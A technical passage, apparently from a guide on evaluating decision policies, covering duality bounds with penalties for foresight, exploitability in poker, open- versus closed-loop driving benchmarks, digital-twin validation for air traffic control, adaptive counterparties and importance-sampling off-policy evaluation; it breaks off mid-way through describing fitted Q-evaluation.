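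Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, developed a general way to reduce this looseness. A later tutorial with the same main title, by Brown and Smith (2022), shows how large the problem can be, using a five-period ordering task small enough to solve exactly. In one version, the perfect-information bound on cost is 248 whether demand is fairly regular or very erratic, because someone who knows the demand buys the right amount at 2 per unit. The lowest cost a policy can achieve without that knowledge is 294 with regular demand and 607 with erratic demand. Measured against the bound, an optimal policy in the erratic case would seem to cost 2.4 times as much as necessary. The gap can therefore depend more on how unpredictable a task is than on how well a system performs it.

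### Charging for foresight

Brown, Smith and Sun's remedy is to let the decision maker see the future but charge for using it. Let z(a, ω) be the charge, or penalty, which depends on the actions and on what chance brings. It has to satisfy one condition: for every policy without foresight, the charge must average zero or less. Then, for any such policy π,

V(π) = E[G(π)] ≤ E[G(π) − z(π)] ≤ E[max over a of {G(a, ω) − z(a, ω)}]

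The first inequality holds because subtracting a charge that averages zero or less cannot lower the average total. The second holds because a decision maker with foresight could always copy π, so the best choice with foresight does at least as well. The expression on the right is an upper bound on the value of every real policy, including the optimal one, a result known as weak duality. Setting the charge to zero gives back the perfect-information bound.

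A suitable charge is easy to construct. Take any guess U at how much the situation at the start of the next period, xₜ₊₁, is worth. In each period, charge the difference between what the decision maker got and what someone without foresight would have expected from the same action:

zₜ = [rₜ + U(xₜ₊₁)] − E[rₜ + U(xₜ₊₁), given what is known at the start of period t]

The adjustment lowers the score after good luck and raises it after bad luck. For any policy that cannot see the future, these changes average to zero whatever the guess U, so a poor guess can make the bound loose but not false.

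The ideal guess is the true value V* of each situation under optimal play. With this guess, the reward minus the charge in period t equals Q(xₜ, aₜ) − V*(xₜ₊₁), where Q is the expected total from taking action aₜ now and playing optimally afterwards. By definition, Q(xₜ, aₜ) is at most V*(xₜ). If we replace each Q with this upper limit and sum over all periods, every V* term cancels except the first. The total therefore cannot exceed V*(x₁), the value of the optimal policy, even with foresight. Following the optimal policy achieves this value, so the bound is exact.

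For example, suppose customers want two units on both days. Without charges, an owner who foresaw this would order 2 units each morning and make 24. The ideal charges of 6.22 and 10.00 reduce that to 7.78. The optimal policy orders 2 and then 1, which makes 18, and its charges of 6.22 and 3.33 leave 8.44. If no customers come on either day, the optimal policy loses 8 but receives refunds of 6.44 and 10.00, which again leaves 8.44. The result is the same in all nine demand sequences.

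Of course, an evaluator who knew V* would not need a bound. The practical value of the method is that crude guesses often work well. Setting U to zero, for instance, removes only the luck in each day's profit. The owner then receives the average profit for the stock on the shelf, but still knows in advance how much will be left over. Calculating this charge requires only single-day averages, and it already removes most of the looseness:

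| Charge for foresight | Upper bound | Gap when ordering 1 first | Gap when ordering 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| One-day charge (U = 0) | 8.67 | 2.00 | 0.22 |
| Ideal charge (U = V*) | 8.44 | 1.78 | 0.00 |

With the one-day charge, an evaluator who doesn't know the shop's best policy can show that ordering 2 first comes within 0.22 of the best possible value, and that ordering 1 first falls short of it by 1.78 to 2.00. In the tutorial's five-period examples, the same kind of charge raised the lower bounds from 41–94% of the optimal cost to 98–100%.

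### Gaps in inventory control and order execution

Brown, Smith and Sun's own study used an inventory problem in which a manager orders stock over ten periods while demand shifts between low, medium and high levels that the manager never observes directly. An exact solution was impractical because it would have required about a trillion separate optimisations. They instead tested, in 84 versions of the task, simple policies that plan at most two periods beyond the current one. Simulating the simplest policy 1,000 times took about seven seconds, and calculating the bound from the same runs added 0.2 seconds.

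In many versions the gap was small enough to show that the simplest policy was good enough. But in one version where demand could collapse, that policy cost $111 and the bound was $92. The researchers compared the policy's orders with those of the decision maker who had foresight, who ordered less just before demand fell. The simple policy did not account for the cost of unwanted leftover stock. They gave it a better estimate of what leftover stock was worth and used the same estimate in the penalty. The new policy cost $107.5 and the new bound was $107.0. The original policy had therefore been only about $4 too expensive, and the other $15 of the gap came from the looseness of the original bound.

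By contrast, *Information Relaxation and A Duality-Driven Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) found a gap of similar size that came mostly from the policy. The paper studied a trader who must buy fixed amounts of three assets over 20 periods, and whose purchases push up the price. Four standard methods had gaps of 8% to 40% of their cost. The paper's algorithm uses the results of each bound calculation as the guess U for the next one, and finally derives a new policy from them. It ended with a gap of about 1% whichever method it started from. One of the four methods had started with a cost of 325 against a bound of 264, a gap of 19%. The improved policy cost 273, which proves that at least 86% of the original gap was due to the policy.

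A small gap shows that a policy is nearly optimal in the model, but a large gap doesn't show that the policy is bad, because the bound may be loose. To interpret a large gap, an evaluator has to find a better policy or a better penalty and see whether the policy's value or the bound changes.

Errors in the calculation can also make the policy look closer to the best possible than it is. The bound is valid only if the evaluator finds the best actions for each known future. If the search stops at a merely good answer, it underestimates the return possible with foresight, and the bound comes out too tight. Chen, Ma and colleagues used a search method with this weakness. They checked the bound by recalculating it with a simpler penalty for which they could be sure of finding the best answer, and got 269.5, almost the same as before. The bound is also suspect if a policy's average return is better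 than it by more than sampling error allows.

An evaluator can grant advantages other than foresight. For investment portfolios, Brown and Smith compared foresight with ignoring transaction costs. In nine examples, ignoring the costs left gaps of 0.19 to 2.22 percentage points of annual return, while foresight with a penalty reduced them to between 0.13 and 0.69. If many small problems share a budget, an evaluator can drop the budget and instead lower the score for exceeding it, which allows each problem to be solved separately. In *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program*, Ye, Zhu and Zhou (2014) proved that adding foresight and a penalty to this method can tighten its bound. They also constructed a case where the budget method's bound is arbitrarily loose on its own but exact with the addition.

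### Applying the bounds to learned policies

The gap is the upper bound minus the policy's average return, whether the policy is a neural network or a hand-written rule. Machine-learning researchers have also used the bounds during learning. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (Jiang, Al-Kanj and Powell, 2017) describes a program that plans the movements of a ride-sharing driver by building a tree of possible decisions. The program skips any branch whose upper bound is below the value of the best action found so far. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (El Shar and Jiang, 2020) uses upper and lower bounds to correct a learning system's value estimates whenever they fall outside that range.

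El Shar and Jiang's method requires a known rule for calculating the next situation from the present one, the action and the chance event. Stock control and energy storage have such rules. Tomorrow's stock, for example, is today's stock plus the order minus sales, and only the demand is uncertain. The method suits medicine poorly because nobody has such a rule for a patient's response to a drug. Even with a complete simulator, the evaluator must be able to find the best actions for a known future. That may be infeasible when an agent can write any code or email for 500 simulated days, which leaves evaluators with rough estimates such as the $2.2B for CEO-Bench.

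### Solving part of the task exactly

If the whole task is too large to solve, an evaluator may be able to solve part of it or a smaller version. In chess, for example, programmers have worked backwards from every possible checkmate, much like the calculation for the shop, and produced tables that give the result of perfect play for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Accuracy is meaningful again in these positions because the optimal values are known. An evaluator can mark a learned player's move as wrong if it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss, and as right otherwise.

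Many games reach the endings that the tables cover, but playing endings well doesn't show that a system handles a crowded board well. The choice of test positions also matters, because a random position from the tables may not resemble those that arise between competent players. The tables also treat all winning moves as equal, even if some make the win much harder for an imperfect player to complete.

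A harder question is whether results from smaller versions of a task still hold at full size. Chen, Ma and colleagues' second experiment offers some evidence. In the experiment, a manager orders stock that takes several periods to arrive, and customers who find nothing on the shelf go elsewhere. The researchers could solve the task exactly when the delay was four periods, because there were only about 60,000 possible situations in each period, but they could not when the delay was ten periods.

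| Delivery delay | Optimal cost | Bound | Short-sighted policy | Improved policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 periods | 541.8 | 539.9 | 563.7 | 542.0 |
| 10 periods | unknown | 771.9 | 829.6 | 779.4 |

At the shorter delay, the short-sighted policy costs 4.0% more than the optimum. At the longer delay, it costs at least 6.4% more, because the improved policy costs 779.4 and the optimum cannot cost more than that. The small version ranked the two policies correctly but understated the difference between them.

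The improved policy's cost is indistinguishable from the optimum at the shorter delay. Its gap to the bound grows from 0.4% there to about 1% at the longer delay, which could mean that the policy is slightly worse or that the bound is looser. The figures are not enough to tell which. Solving several small versions of the task would at least show whether a policy's regret grows with size. If it does, the regret on the largest solved version is probably lower than on the real task.

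### Exploitability in two-player games

In a game against an opponent, a policy has no single value, because its return depends on how the opponent plays. For two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, researchers measure the worst case. Let u(π, b) be the average payoff of policy π against an opponent who plays b, and let v be the highest average payoff that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The *exploitability* of π is

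v − min over b of u(π, b)

The exploitability of π is how far its expected payoff falls below v, the best payoff a player can guarantee, when π faces the opponent best suited to beating it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, v is 0. A player who chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each has an exploitability of 0.10, because an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.10 per round.

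Finding the best opponent can be hard because, once π is fixed, choosing how to play against it is itself a dynamic decision task, whose optimum may be as hard to find as any other. Researchers have found the best opponent in a few large games. *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) presents a strategy for a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand against it.

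Poker without fixed bet sizes is far larger, so Lisý and Bowling (2017) used an approximate opponent in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. Their program tracks which cards its opponent could be holding and picks the action that looks best if nobody bets again. It beat leading poker programs by several big blinds per hand, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose only 0.75. Those programs had done well in competitions against one another, where no opponent was looking for these weaknesses.

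When such a search succeeds, it proves that the policy has a weakness, because its true exploitability is at least as large as the loss found. A failed search proves much less. In the rock-paper-scissors example, a tester who tried only scissors would lose 0.10 per round and might conclude that the player was sound. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepStack* that Lisý and Bowling's method lost to their own poker program. This is some evidence in the program's favour, since the method had heavily beaten rival programs, but a different opponent might still beat it. This is a practical concern, since researchers later found ways to beat very strong Go systems.

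Proving that a player has no serious weakness would require an upper bound on what the best opponent could win against it. In principle, the evaluator could get one by giving the opponent knowledge of future events or a view of the hidden cards. But without a good penalty for using this extra information, an opponent who can see the cards would win heavily even against a perfect player.

### The model's optimum and the world's

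All the upper bounds in this section are averages over the chance events of a model, so they limit what a policy can earn in that model. If an owner mistakes the quiet street for the busy one, the policy's simulated value and the ideal bound are both 8.44, so its regret is zero in the model but 1.15 on the real street.

A wrong model can also make the bound too low. If customers actually wanted two units every day, the owner could earn 24 by ordering two each morning, twice the perfect-information bound of 12. If a real system keeps earning more than the bound, that is therefore good evidence that the model is wrong.

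An evaluator can reduce the risk by repeating the calculation under several plausible models and reporting the gap in each. For the shop, the difference between the two streets would clearly show that someone should count customers before relying on the policy. This helps only if one of the models resembles the real conditions. A model may also leave out useful actions. The shop's calculation compares only different orders at a fixed price, so an owner who placed the best order would have zero calculated regret even if charging 11 would have earned more.

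## Testing a policy in a simulator

A simulator is a model of the environment that an evaluator can run. The policy acts in the simulator and the evaluator records the returns, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the best policy. But the results can be misleading if the policy's actions don't affect the situations it faces later in the test, or if the simulator responds differently from the real environment.

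### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop driving test, the evaluator scores the path that the system plans from a recorded scene, and the next scene shows the view from wherever the human driver went. In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planned path and produces the camera images for its new position.

Between these, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, distinguish tests in which the other road users only repeat recorded movements. Two separate properties matter here, and three driving benchmarks combine them differently:

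| Benchmark | Do the system's actions determine what it sees next? | Do other road users respond? |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | No | No |
| DriveE2E | Yes | No |
| Bench2Drive | Yes | Yes |

NAVSIM simulates a system's four-second plan among recorded traffic, but it doesn't show the system the views that result from that plan. Such tests are fast and repeatable, whereas a closed-loop test can take hours per system and give a different score each time.

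### How small errors compound

Suppose a driving policy is trained to imitate a human teacher, and it chooses a different action once in 1,000 steps in the situations the teacher meets. An open-loop test would show 99.9% agreement, but in a closed-loop test one wrong action can lead the policy into unfamiliar situations and cause more errors.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run (the horizon), ε the error rate in the teacher's situations, and J the average total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

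J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The square comes from two effects of a longer run: it gives the learner more chances to make a first error, and leaves more steps to lose afterwards. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains this with a learner that never recovers. The chance that its first error comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and it then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With ε = 0.001, the average numbers of lost steps are:

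| Steps in a run | If every error costs one step | If the first error is fatal | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a learner never recovers from its first error, doubling the run from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. The loss can reach the limit if all the errors fall on the first step. For example, a learner that goes wrong on the first step in 10% of 100-step runs and never recovers loses 10 steps per run on average, although its error rate is only one in 1,000 steps.

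The result describes the worst case because it assumes nothing about recovery. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that if the teacher could take over after any wrong action and limit the extra cost to u, the learner's extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the limit over 100 steps is 0.5 instead of 10. However, ε must now be the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches, and an evaluator can measure that only by letting the learner run.

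Researchers disagree about how often the loss grows with the square of the horizon in practice. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that for a given number of demonstrations the loss can grow only linearly with the horizon, provided that the teacher is consistent and the model can copy it exactly, uses the same parameters at every step, and is trained by minimising the logarithmic loss. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner saw only part of the state, performance did get worse with the horizon. The paper suggests that the main cause was that the model could not represent the teacher's policy, rather than a shortage of data. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, the loss can grow even faster than the square of the horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*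 (2026) proves that an error can roughly double with every step.

Much of this disagreement is about how to train a policy. It doesn't help an evaluator who knows only how often a finished system's choices differ from its teacher's in recorded situations, because the worst case given that rate is still T²ε.

### Do open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving?

Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published scores on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (May 2026). They started with 15 driving systems and found complete data for eight. NAVSIM's score combines avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping a time margin before possible collisions, making progress and driving comfortably. Bench2Drive measures how much of each of 220 short routes a system completes and reduces the score for each infraction.

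The two benchmarks ranked the eight systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship). Of the separate NAVSIM measures, progress had the strongest correlation with the closed-loop score, at 0.83, and collision avoidance had only 0.45. An older open-loop measure, the distance between the planned path and the human's path, was a poor predictor. The figures that Wang and colleagues list for seven systems give a rank correlation of −0.14, where −1 would be ideal because smaller distances are better. (The paper states −0.36, which is still weak.)

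Three of the 28 pairs of systems changed order between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. SafeDrive had the best collision score and ranked third on NAVSIM, but came fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues think it drove too cautiously and lost points for slowness. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Bench2Drive scoring rules used for these figures report slow driving separately and allow extra time.

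Eight systems are enough to show that the two scores are related, because a correlation this strong would occur by chance only about once in 500 comparisons if they weren't. But a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the overall correlation, and of −0.4 to 0.9 for collision avoidance. We therefore can't conclude from these data that progress predicts closed-loop driving better than collision avoidance does. Several simpler formulas that Wang and colleagues tried also reached exactly 0.90, so the data don't show which formula is best either.

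NAVSIM seems useful for rejecting weak systems early, but not for choosing between the leaders, which is where a buyer would most want to use it. All three reversals occurred among the five systems with the highest NAVSIM scores, and the correlation within that group is only 0.60. Some closed-loop gaps may also be due to chance. The same system's score can vary by about 5 points between runs, and Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, for example, are only 2.3 points apart.

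### Why leading systems fail simple turns

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) tested six published driving models on one basic skill, turning at junctions. The 269 test turns came from three closed-loop simulators, all built from recordings of real roads. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and their plans succeeded on 86–95% of NAVSIM's turns. In closed loop, the six models passed only 36% of turns on average, even though the pass rule was more lenient.

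A replay of the human driver's original path passed 88–100% of the turns, which shows the turns were possible. It doesn't show the simulated images were good enough, because a replayed path doesn't depend on them. The results on straight roads in one simulator are better evidence about the images. Three of the models passed 87–91% of straight stretches there, but only 33–41% of turns.

Gao and colleagues also measured compounding error directly in a model called garage. When they placed the car where the human driver had been inside a junction, the model's planned path deviated from the human's by more than a metre in 2–3% of frames. When the model drove the car, this rose to 12%.

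They then changed the car's position or direction to see which errors mattered. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, in the more harmful direction, made three models fail between 18% and 32% of the turns they otherwise passed. Moving it sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's small heading error made 36 of 71 failed turns succeed, while the same corrections in random directions made 3 succeed. These experiments are stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between benchmarks, but they don't explain why the models fail to correct their own heading.

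Training a driving model on situations it reached itself improved its performance. In DAgger, a method introduced by Ross and colleagues, the learner drives, a teacher labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on these examples too. Gao and colleagues applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model that initially passed 19% of turns in one simulator. Training on driving logs raised this to 51%, and DAgger then raised it to 76%.

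### Validating a simulator: the UK air traffic twin

A closed-loop result is useful only if the simulator responds to actions much as the real environment would. A *digital twin* is a simulator built to match one particular real system. NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, worked with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute to build one of the airspace controlled from its London centre. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports that the user chooses which sectors an AI agent controls. Aircraft in those sectors respond to the agent's instructions, called clearances, while aircraft elsewhere follow recorded paths.

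The twin also reproduces exercises from NATS's training college, so that instructors can grade agents on the tasks that trainees face. The exercises contain deliberate conflicts between aircraft, and a twin that moved the aircraft differently could remove a conflict or create a new one. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, checked this as follows:

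1. Take the log of a trainee's session on the college simulator, including the wind, the aircraft's starting positions and every clearance.
2. Start the twin in the same conditions and issue the same clearances.
3. Compare each aircraft's path in the twin with its path in the log.

College instructors suggested limits of 5 flight levels vertically (500 feet) and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally. These are half the minimum separation that controllers must maintain, and the instructors judged that smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts. The three exercises used for grading gave these results:

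| Exercise | Sessions replayed | Aircraft within the limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The researchers left out aircraft that never entered the sector and those that received types of clearance the twin doesn't use for these exercises. They then checked the remaining aircraft by hand to confirm that no intended conflict had disappeared and no new one had appeared.

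This is a good way to validate a simulator, because people who know the task chose the limits by judging which errors would matter. One weakness is that the limits apply to each aircraft separately. If two aircraft were each misplaced by 2.5 miles towards the other, they would be 5 miles closer together than they should be, which is the whole minimum separation. The small average errors make this unlikely, but a direct comparison of the distances between aircraft would rule it out.

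The college log also comes from a simulator, so the match shows only that the twin reproduces the simulated exercises. Pepper and colleagues separately tested the twin against a week of real flight records from 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its most likely prediction was wrong by 566 feet per minute on average, compared with 1,009 for a standard performance model. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't establish how accurate a twin has to be for testing agents. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which sets out the wider argument for trusting the twin, notes that an agent and twin used together may need separate assurance.

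### Why matching the past is not enough

The replayed clearances came from trainees who had all learned the same techniques, so an agent that gives unusual instructions may put aircraft into situations where nobody has checked the twin.

The two-day shop shows how serious this problem can be. Suppose the owner has always started with 1 unit, restocked to 1 when the shelf was empty, and recorded sales but not customers who left empty-handed. The shop sold nothing on a third of days and one unit on the rest. Someone uses these records to build a simulator in which demand is 0 a third of the time and 1 otherwise. It reproduces the old records perfectly, because with only one unit on the shelf, a day with two customers produced the same record as a day with one.

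| First order | Value in the simulator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 units | 5.33 | 8.44 |

The simulator is exactly right about the old policy but ranks the new one wrongly. Stocking two units on a few randomly chosen mornings would soon reveal the error, whereas collecting more records of the old policy would not.

Hidden causes create a similar problem. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked especially ill, and the records don't show how ill they looked, a simulator fitted to the records may make the drug seem harmful. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) explains that such records can't be used to confirm a simulator's predictions about interventions without strong assumptions, such as that no hidden factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. The paper develops a test that uses the records to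 prove some predictions wrong, even when hidden factors are present, but passing the test doesn't prove that a simulator is accurate.

One way to reduce the risk is to model as little as possible. The simulator in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (2026) replays outside events from past records and uses a learned model only for the effects of decisions. This works only if the policy doesn't influence the replayed events and the learned model is accurate enough for the new policy. A simulator of a shop could safely replay customers' past demand, but not past sales, because those depended on how much stock the owner had ordered.

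People are harder to simulate accurately because their behaviour depends on the system they are talking to. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines simulated users that developers build from conversations with an old system and steer with labels describing the conversation. When these simulated users talk to a new system, the variance of the resulting estimates can grow exponentially with conversation length.

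### Giving both policies the same luck

An evaluator can compare two policies with far fewer simulated runs by giving both the same random events. In the shop, the evaluator draws the demand for both days, runs each policy against it, and records the difference in their returns. Each policy's average return stays the same, but much of the luck cancels out of the difference because a day with many customers helps both policies.

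For policies A and B, the variance of the difference (its average squared distance from the mean) is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two returns rise and fall together. It is zero when the policies face independent demand. In the shop, the variances are 30.2 for ordering 1 first and 63.8 for ordering 2 first, and the covariance is 38.8 with shared demand. Sharing the demand therefore reduces the variance of the difference from 94.0 to 16.4.

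The true difference is 1.78. The number of runs n at which this equals two standard errors is n = 4 × variance / 1.78²:

- With independent demand, the evaluator needs about 119 runs of each policy, or 238 in total.
- With the same demand, the evaluator needs about 21 pairs, or 42 runs in total.

Even then, the observed difference would be less than two standard errors about half the time, since it is as likely to be below 1.78 as above. About 41 pairs would give roughly an 80% chance of a difference greater than two standard errors.

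In a larger simulator, starting both runs from the same random seed may not give them the same chance events. If one policy sends an extra email and the simulator draws a random number to decide the reply, every later draw in that run shifts by one place, so the weather or a customer's demand can differ between the runs. The programmer can prevent this by giving each source of chance, such as the weather or each customer's demand, its own sequence of random numbers.

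Sharing events between policies doesn't remove the need for many different events, which a single random seed, as in CEO-Bench, doesn't provide.

### Signs that a simulator is misleading

A policy trained or selected in a simulator may exploit the simulator's flaws. Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the shop simulator refund 5 for each unsold unit, when a unit costs 4. The error changes the results only modestly for someone ordering one or two units, but it makes ordering as many as possible the best policy in the simulator. An evaluator who tries hundreds of policies and keeps the highest scorer will also tend to pick one whose score is inflated by such errors.

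An evaluator should be suspicious of returns that exceed a trustworthy upper bound and strategies that an expert finds absurd. Watching the highest-scoring runs often reveals how a policy exploits flaws in the simulator. Adding realistic variation can also expose a policy that depends on unrealistic precision. For instance, the air traffic twin can vary climb rates and delay pilots' responses, so an agent can't rely on every aircraft obeying instantly.

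Another warning sign is a ranking that changes between simulators. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, each of the three simulators had a different winner among the six published models:

| Model | Turns passed in AlpaSim | Turns passed in Odyssey | Turns passed in HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
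| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |

Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but the gap between WA-JEPA's 9% and Alpamayo's 66% in AlpaSim is not. The developers of five of the seven models, including the researchers' own, had trained them or reported results in one of the three simulators. These models passed 64% of turns in the simulator their developers had used and 36% in the other two. The developers may have fitted their models to one simulator's quirks, or just chosen the versions that scored best in it. In both cases, a buyer should give more weight to results from a simulator that the developer did not use.

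Scoring rules can also change which system ranks higher. Bench2Drive has one set of rules that lowers the main score for slow driving and another that reports slowness separately. In the figures that Wang and colleagues collected, the VAD system scores 1.7 points higher than UniAD under the first set and 3.5 points lower under the second. Both gaps are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so the evaluator should report a tie.

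Other actors that don't react to the policy can make it look better or worse than it is. A car that cuts in closely may look safe if the driver behind never brakes or swerves, and a car that stops sensibly may be hit from behind by a recorded vehicle that can't respond. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless uses recorded traffic for its benchmark, because simulating every road user's reactions was resource-intensive and existing models of reactive drivers produced erratic behaviour at busy junctions. An evaluator who makes the same choice can rerun a sample of scenes with reactive traffic and check whether the ranking of policies changes.

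### Tests in which the other side adapts

Simulated traffic that reacts to the AI still follows fixed rules. A simulated driver may brake when the AI cuts in, but it will respond the same way every time. Real drivers might learn that the AI always gives way and start pushing in front of it.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that evaluations should include this kind of learning. It describes an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is the distribution of interactions in the test and μ is the rule for scoring them. In a static evaluation, D is the same for every policy tested. In a dynamic evaluation, D depends on the policy because the people or programs it deals with (its *counterparties*) change their own policies in response.

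Suppose an AI buyer discovers that a supplier always accepts 10% below the list price, so it pays 90 for goods listed at 100. In a test where the supplier never adapts, the buyer would save 10 on every order. A real supplier could raise the list price to 111, and the buyer would then pay about 100 using the same tactic. Trivedi and colleagues call such a policy self-undermining, because exploiting a pattern more aggressively gives others a stronger reason to change it.

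Trivedi and colleagues set out several requirements for a useful test with simulated counterparties. The counterparties must adapt strategically rather than randomly, and at a realistic speed. The designer must decide how many levels deep each side models the other's reasoning, since "I think that you think that I think" could continue forever. The designer must also specify what kind of stable outcome the test should measure, because the same participants might settle into either cooperation or a price war. Finally, scores must be comparable across runs, systems and groups of counterparties. Trivedi and colleagues say that no existing approach meets all these requirements.

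Possible counterparties include simulated populations that learn, attackers who improve between attempts, and real people who return for several sessions. Validating any of these is harder than validating the air traffic twin, because NATS could replay what trainees had already done, but nobody has records of how people adapt to an unreleased system. The paper argues for such tests but doesn't run one, so it provides no evidence that they predict performance after release better than fixed tests do.

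Adaptation also makes it harder to test two policies under the same conditions. Even if both start with identical counterparties and random events, the counterparties will learn different things from each policy and soon behave differently. The test should measure this divergence too, so an evaluator should keep the starting conditions and learning rules the same and report the score for each round. A buyer whose savings fall steadily from 10 in the first round to 0 in the fifth has the same average as one that saves 5 in every round, but the second is the better choice for a long contract.

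## Estimating a policy's value from past records

Many organisations hold records of real decisions and their outcomes, so an evaluator may not need a simulator. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy from records of decisions made under another. The policy that produced the records is called the *behaviour policy*, and it is usually that of human staff.

This approach is cheap and puts nobody at risk, and in medicine it is often the only evaluation a system gets. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of systems that learned treatment policies from patient records. Of these, 45 evaluated the system on past records alone, two used a simulated environment, and three tested the system in a trial with patients.

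The main difficulty is that records never show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. The evaluator has to estimate that from similar patients who got the other treatment. The estimate goes wrong if there are too few such patients, or if they differed from the original patient in ways the records don't show.

### Reweighting the records

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to records in which the staff happened to act as the new policy would. The probability of a patient's whole history is the product of the probabilities of each decision and each response by the patient. Responses depend on the treatment but not on who chose it, so they cancel when we divide the history's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Only the decisions remain. If π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and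 μ(a | s) is the same probability for the staff, patient i gets the weight

wᵢ = product over all decisions t of π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ)

With n patients and returns Gᵢ, the estimated value is

V(IS) = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

For example, suppose each patient needs five decisions, each between treatments A and B. The staff choose B 20% of the time, and the new policy always chooses B. All five decisions match the new policy in 0.2⁵ = 0.032% of records, or about 3 patients in 10,000. Each of these patients gets a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125, and everyone else gets zero.

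If three patients match and two of them survive, the estimated survival rate is 2 × 3,125 / 10,000 = 62.5%. If four match and all survive, the estimate is an impossible 125%. The chance that nobody matches is 4%, in which case the estimate is zero.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V(WIS) = Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The two estimates become 67% and 100%, though the 67% is still only the survival rate of three people. Estimates from this version always stay within the range of the observed outcomes and usually vary much less. They are somewhat biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate.

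### How many records are left

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the reweighted ones:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For three patients with equal weights, it is 3. It falls more slowly if the new policy stays closer to what the staff did. A policy that chooses B 60% of the time multiplies a patient's weight by 3 for each B (0.6/0.2) and by 0.5 for each A (0.4/0.8). The average squared weight after one decision is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2, so each decision halves the effective sample size. Starting from 10,000 records, the approximate results are:

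| How often the new policy chooses B | ESS after one decision | ESS after five decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9,412 | 7,385 |
| 60% | 5,000 | 312 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 3 |

The calculated effective sample size can also be too high. With ten decisions, the 60% policy should leave about 10 effective records. Under that policy, 17% of patients would get B at least eight times, but on average fewer than one in 10,000 records shows such a history, and nearly half of all sets of 10,000 records contain none. In those sets, the calculated effective sample size would be about 100, because the patients who should carry the largest weights are missing.

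### Predicting value one step at a time

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids multiplying weights by building a model of how much each action is worth. It works backwards, like the calculation for the two-day shop:

1. Fit a model Q that predicts the last reward from the last state and action, using every record.
2. Calculate the value of each final state under the new policy by averaging these predictions over the actions it would take: V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summed over the actions a.
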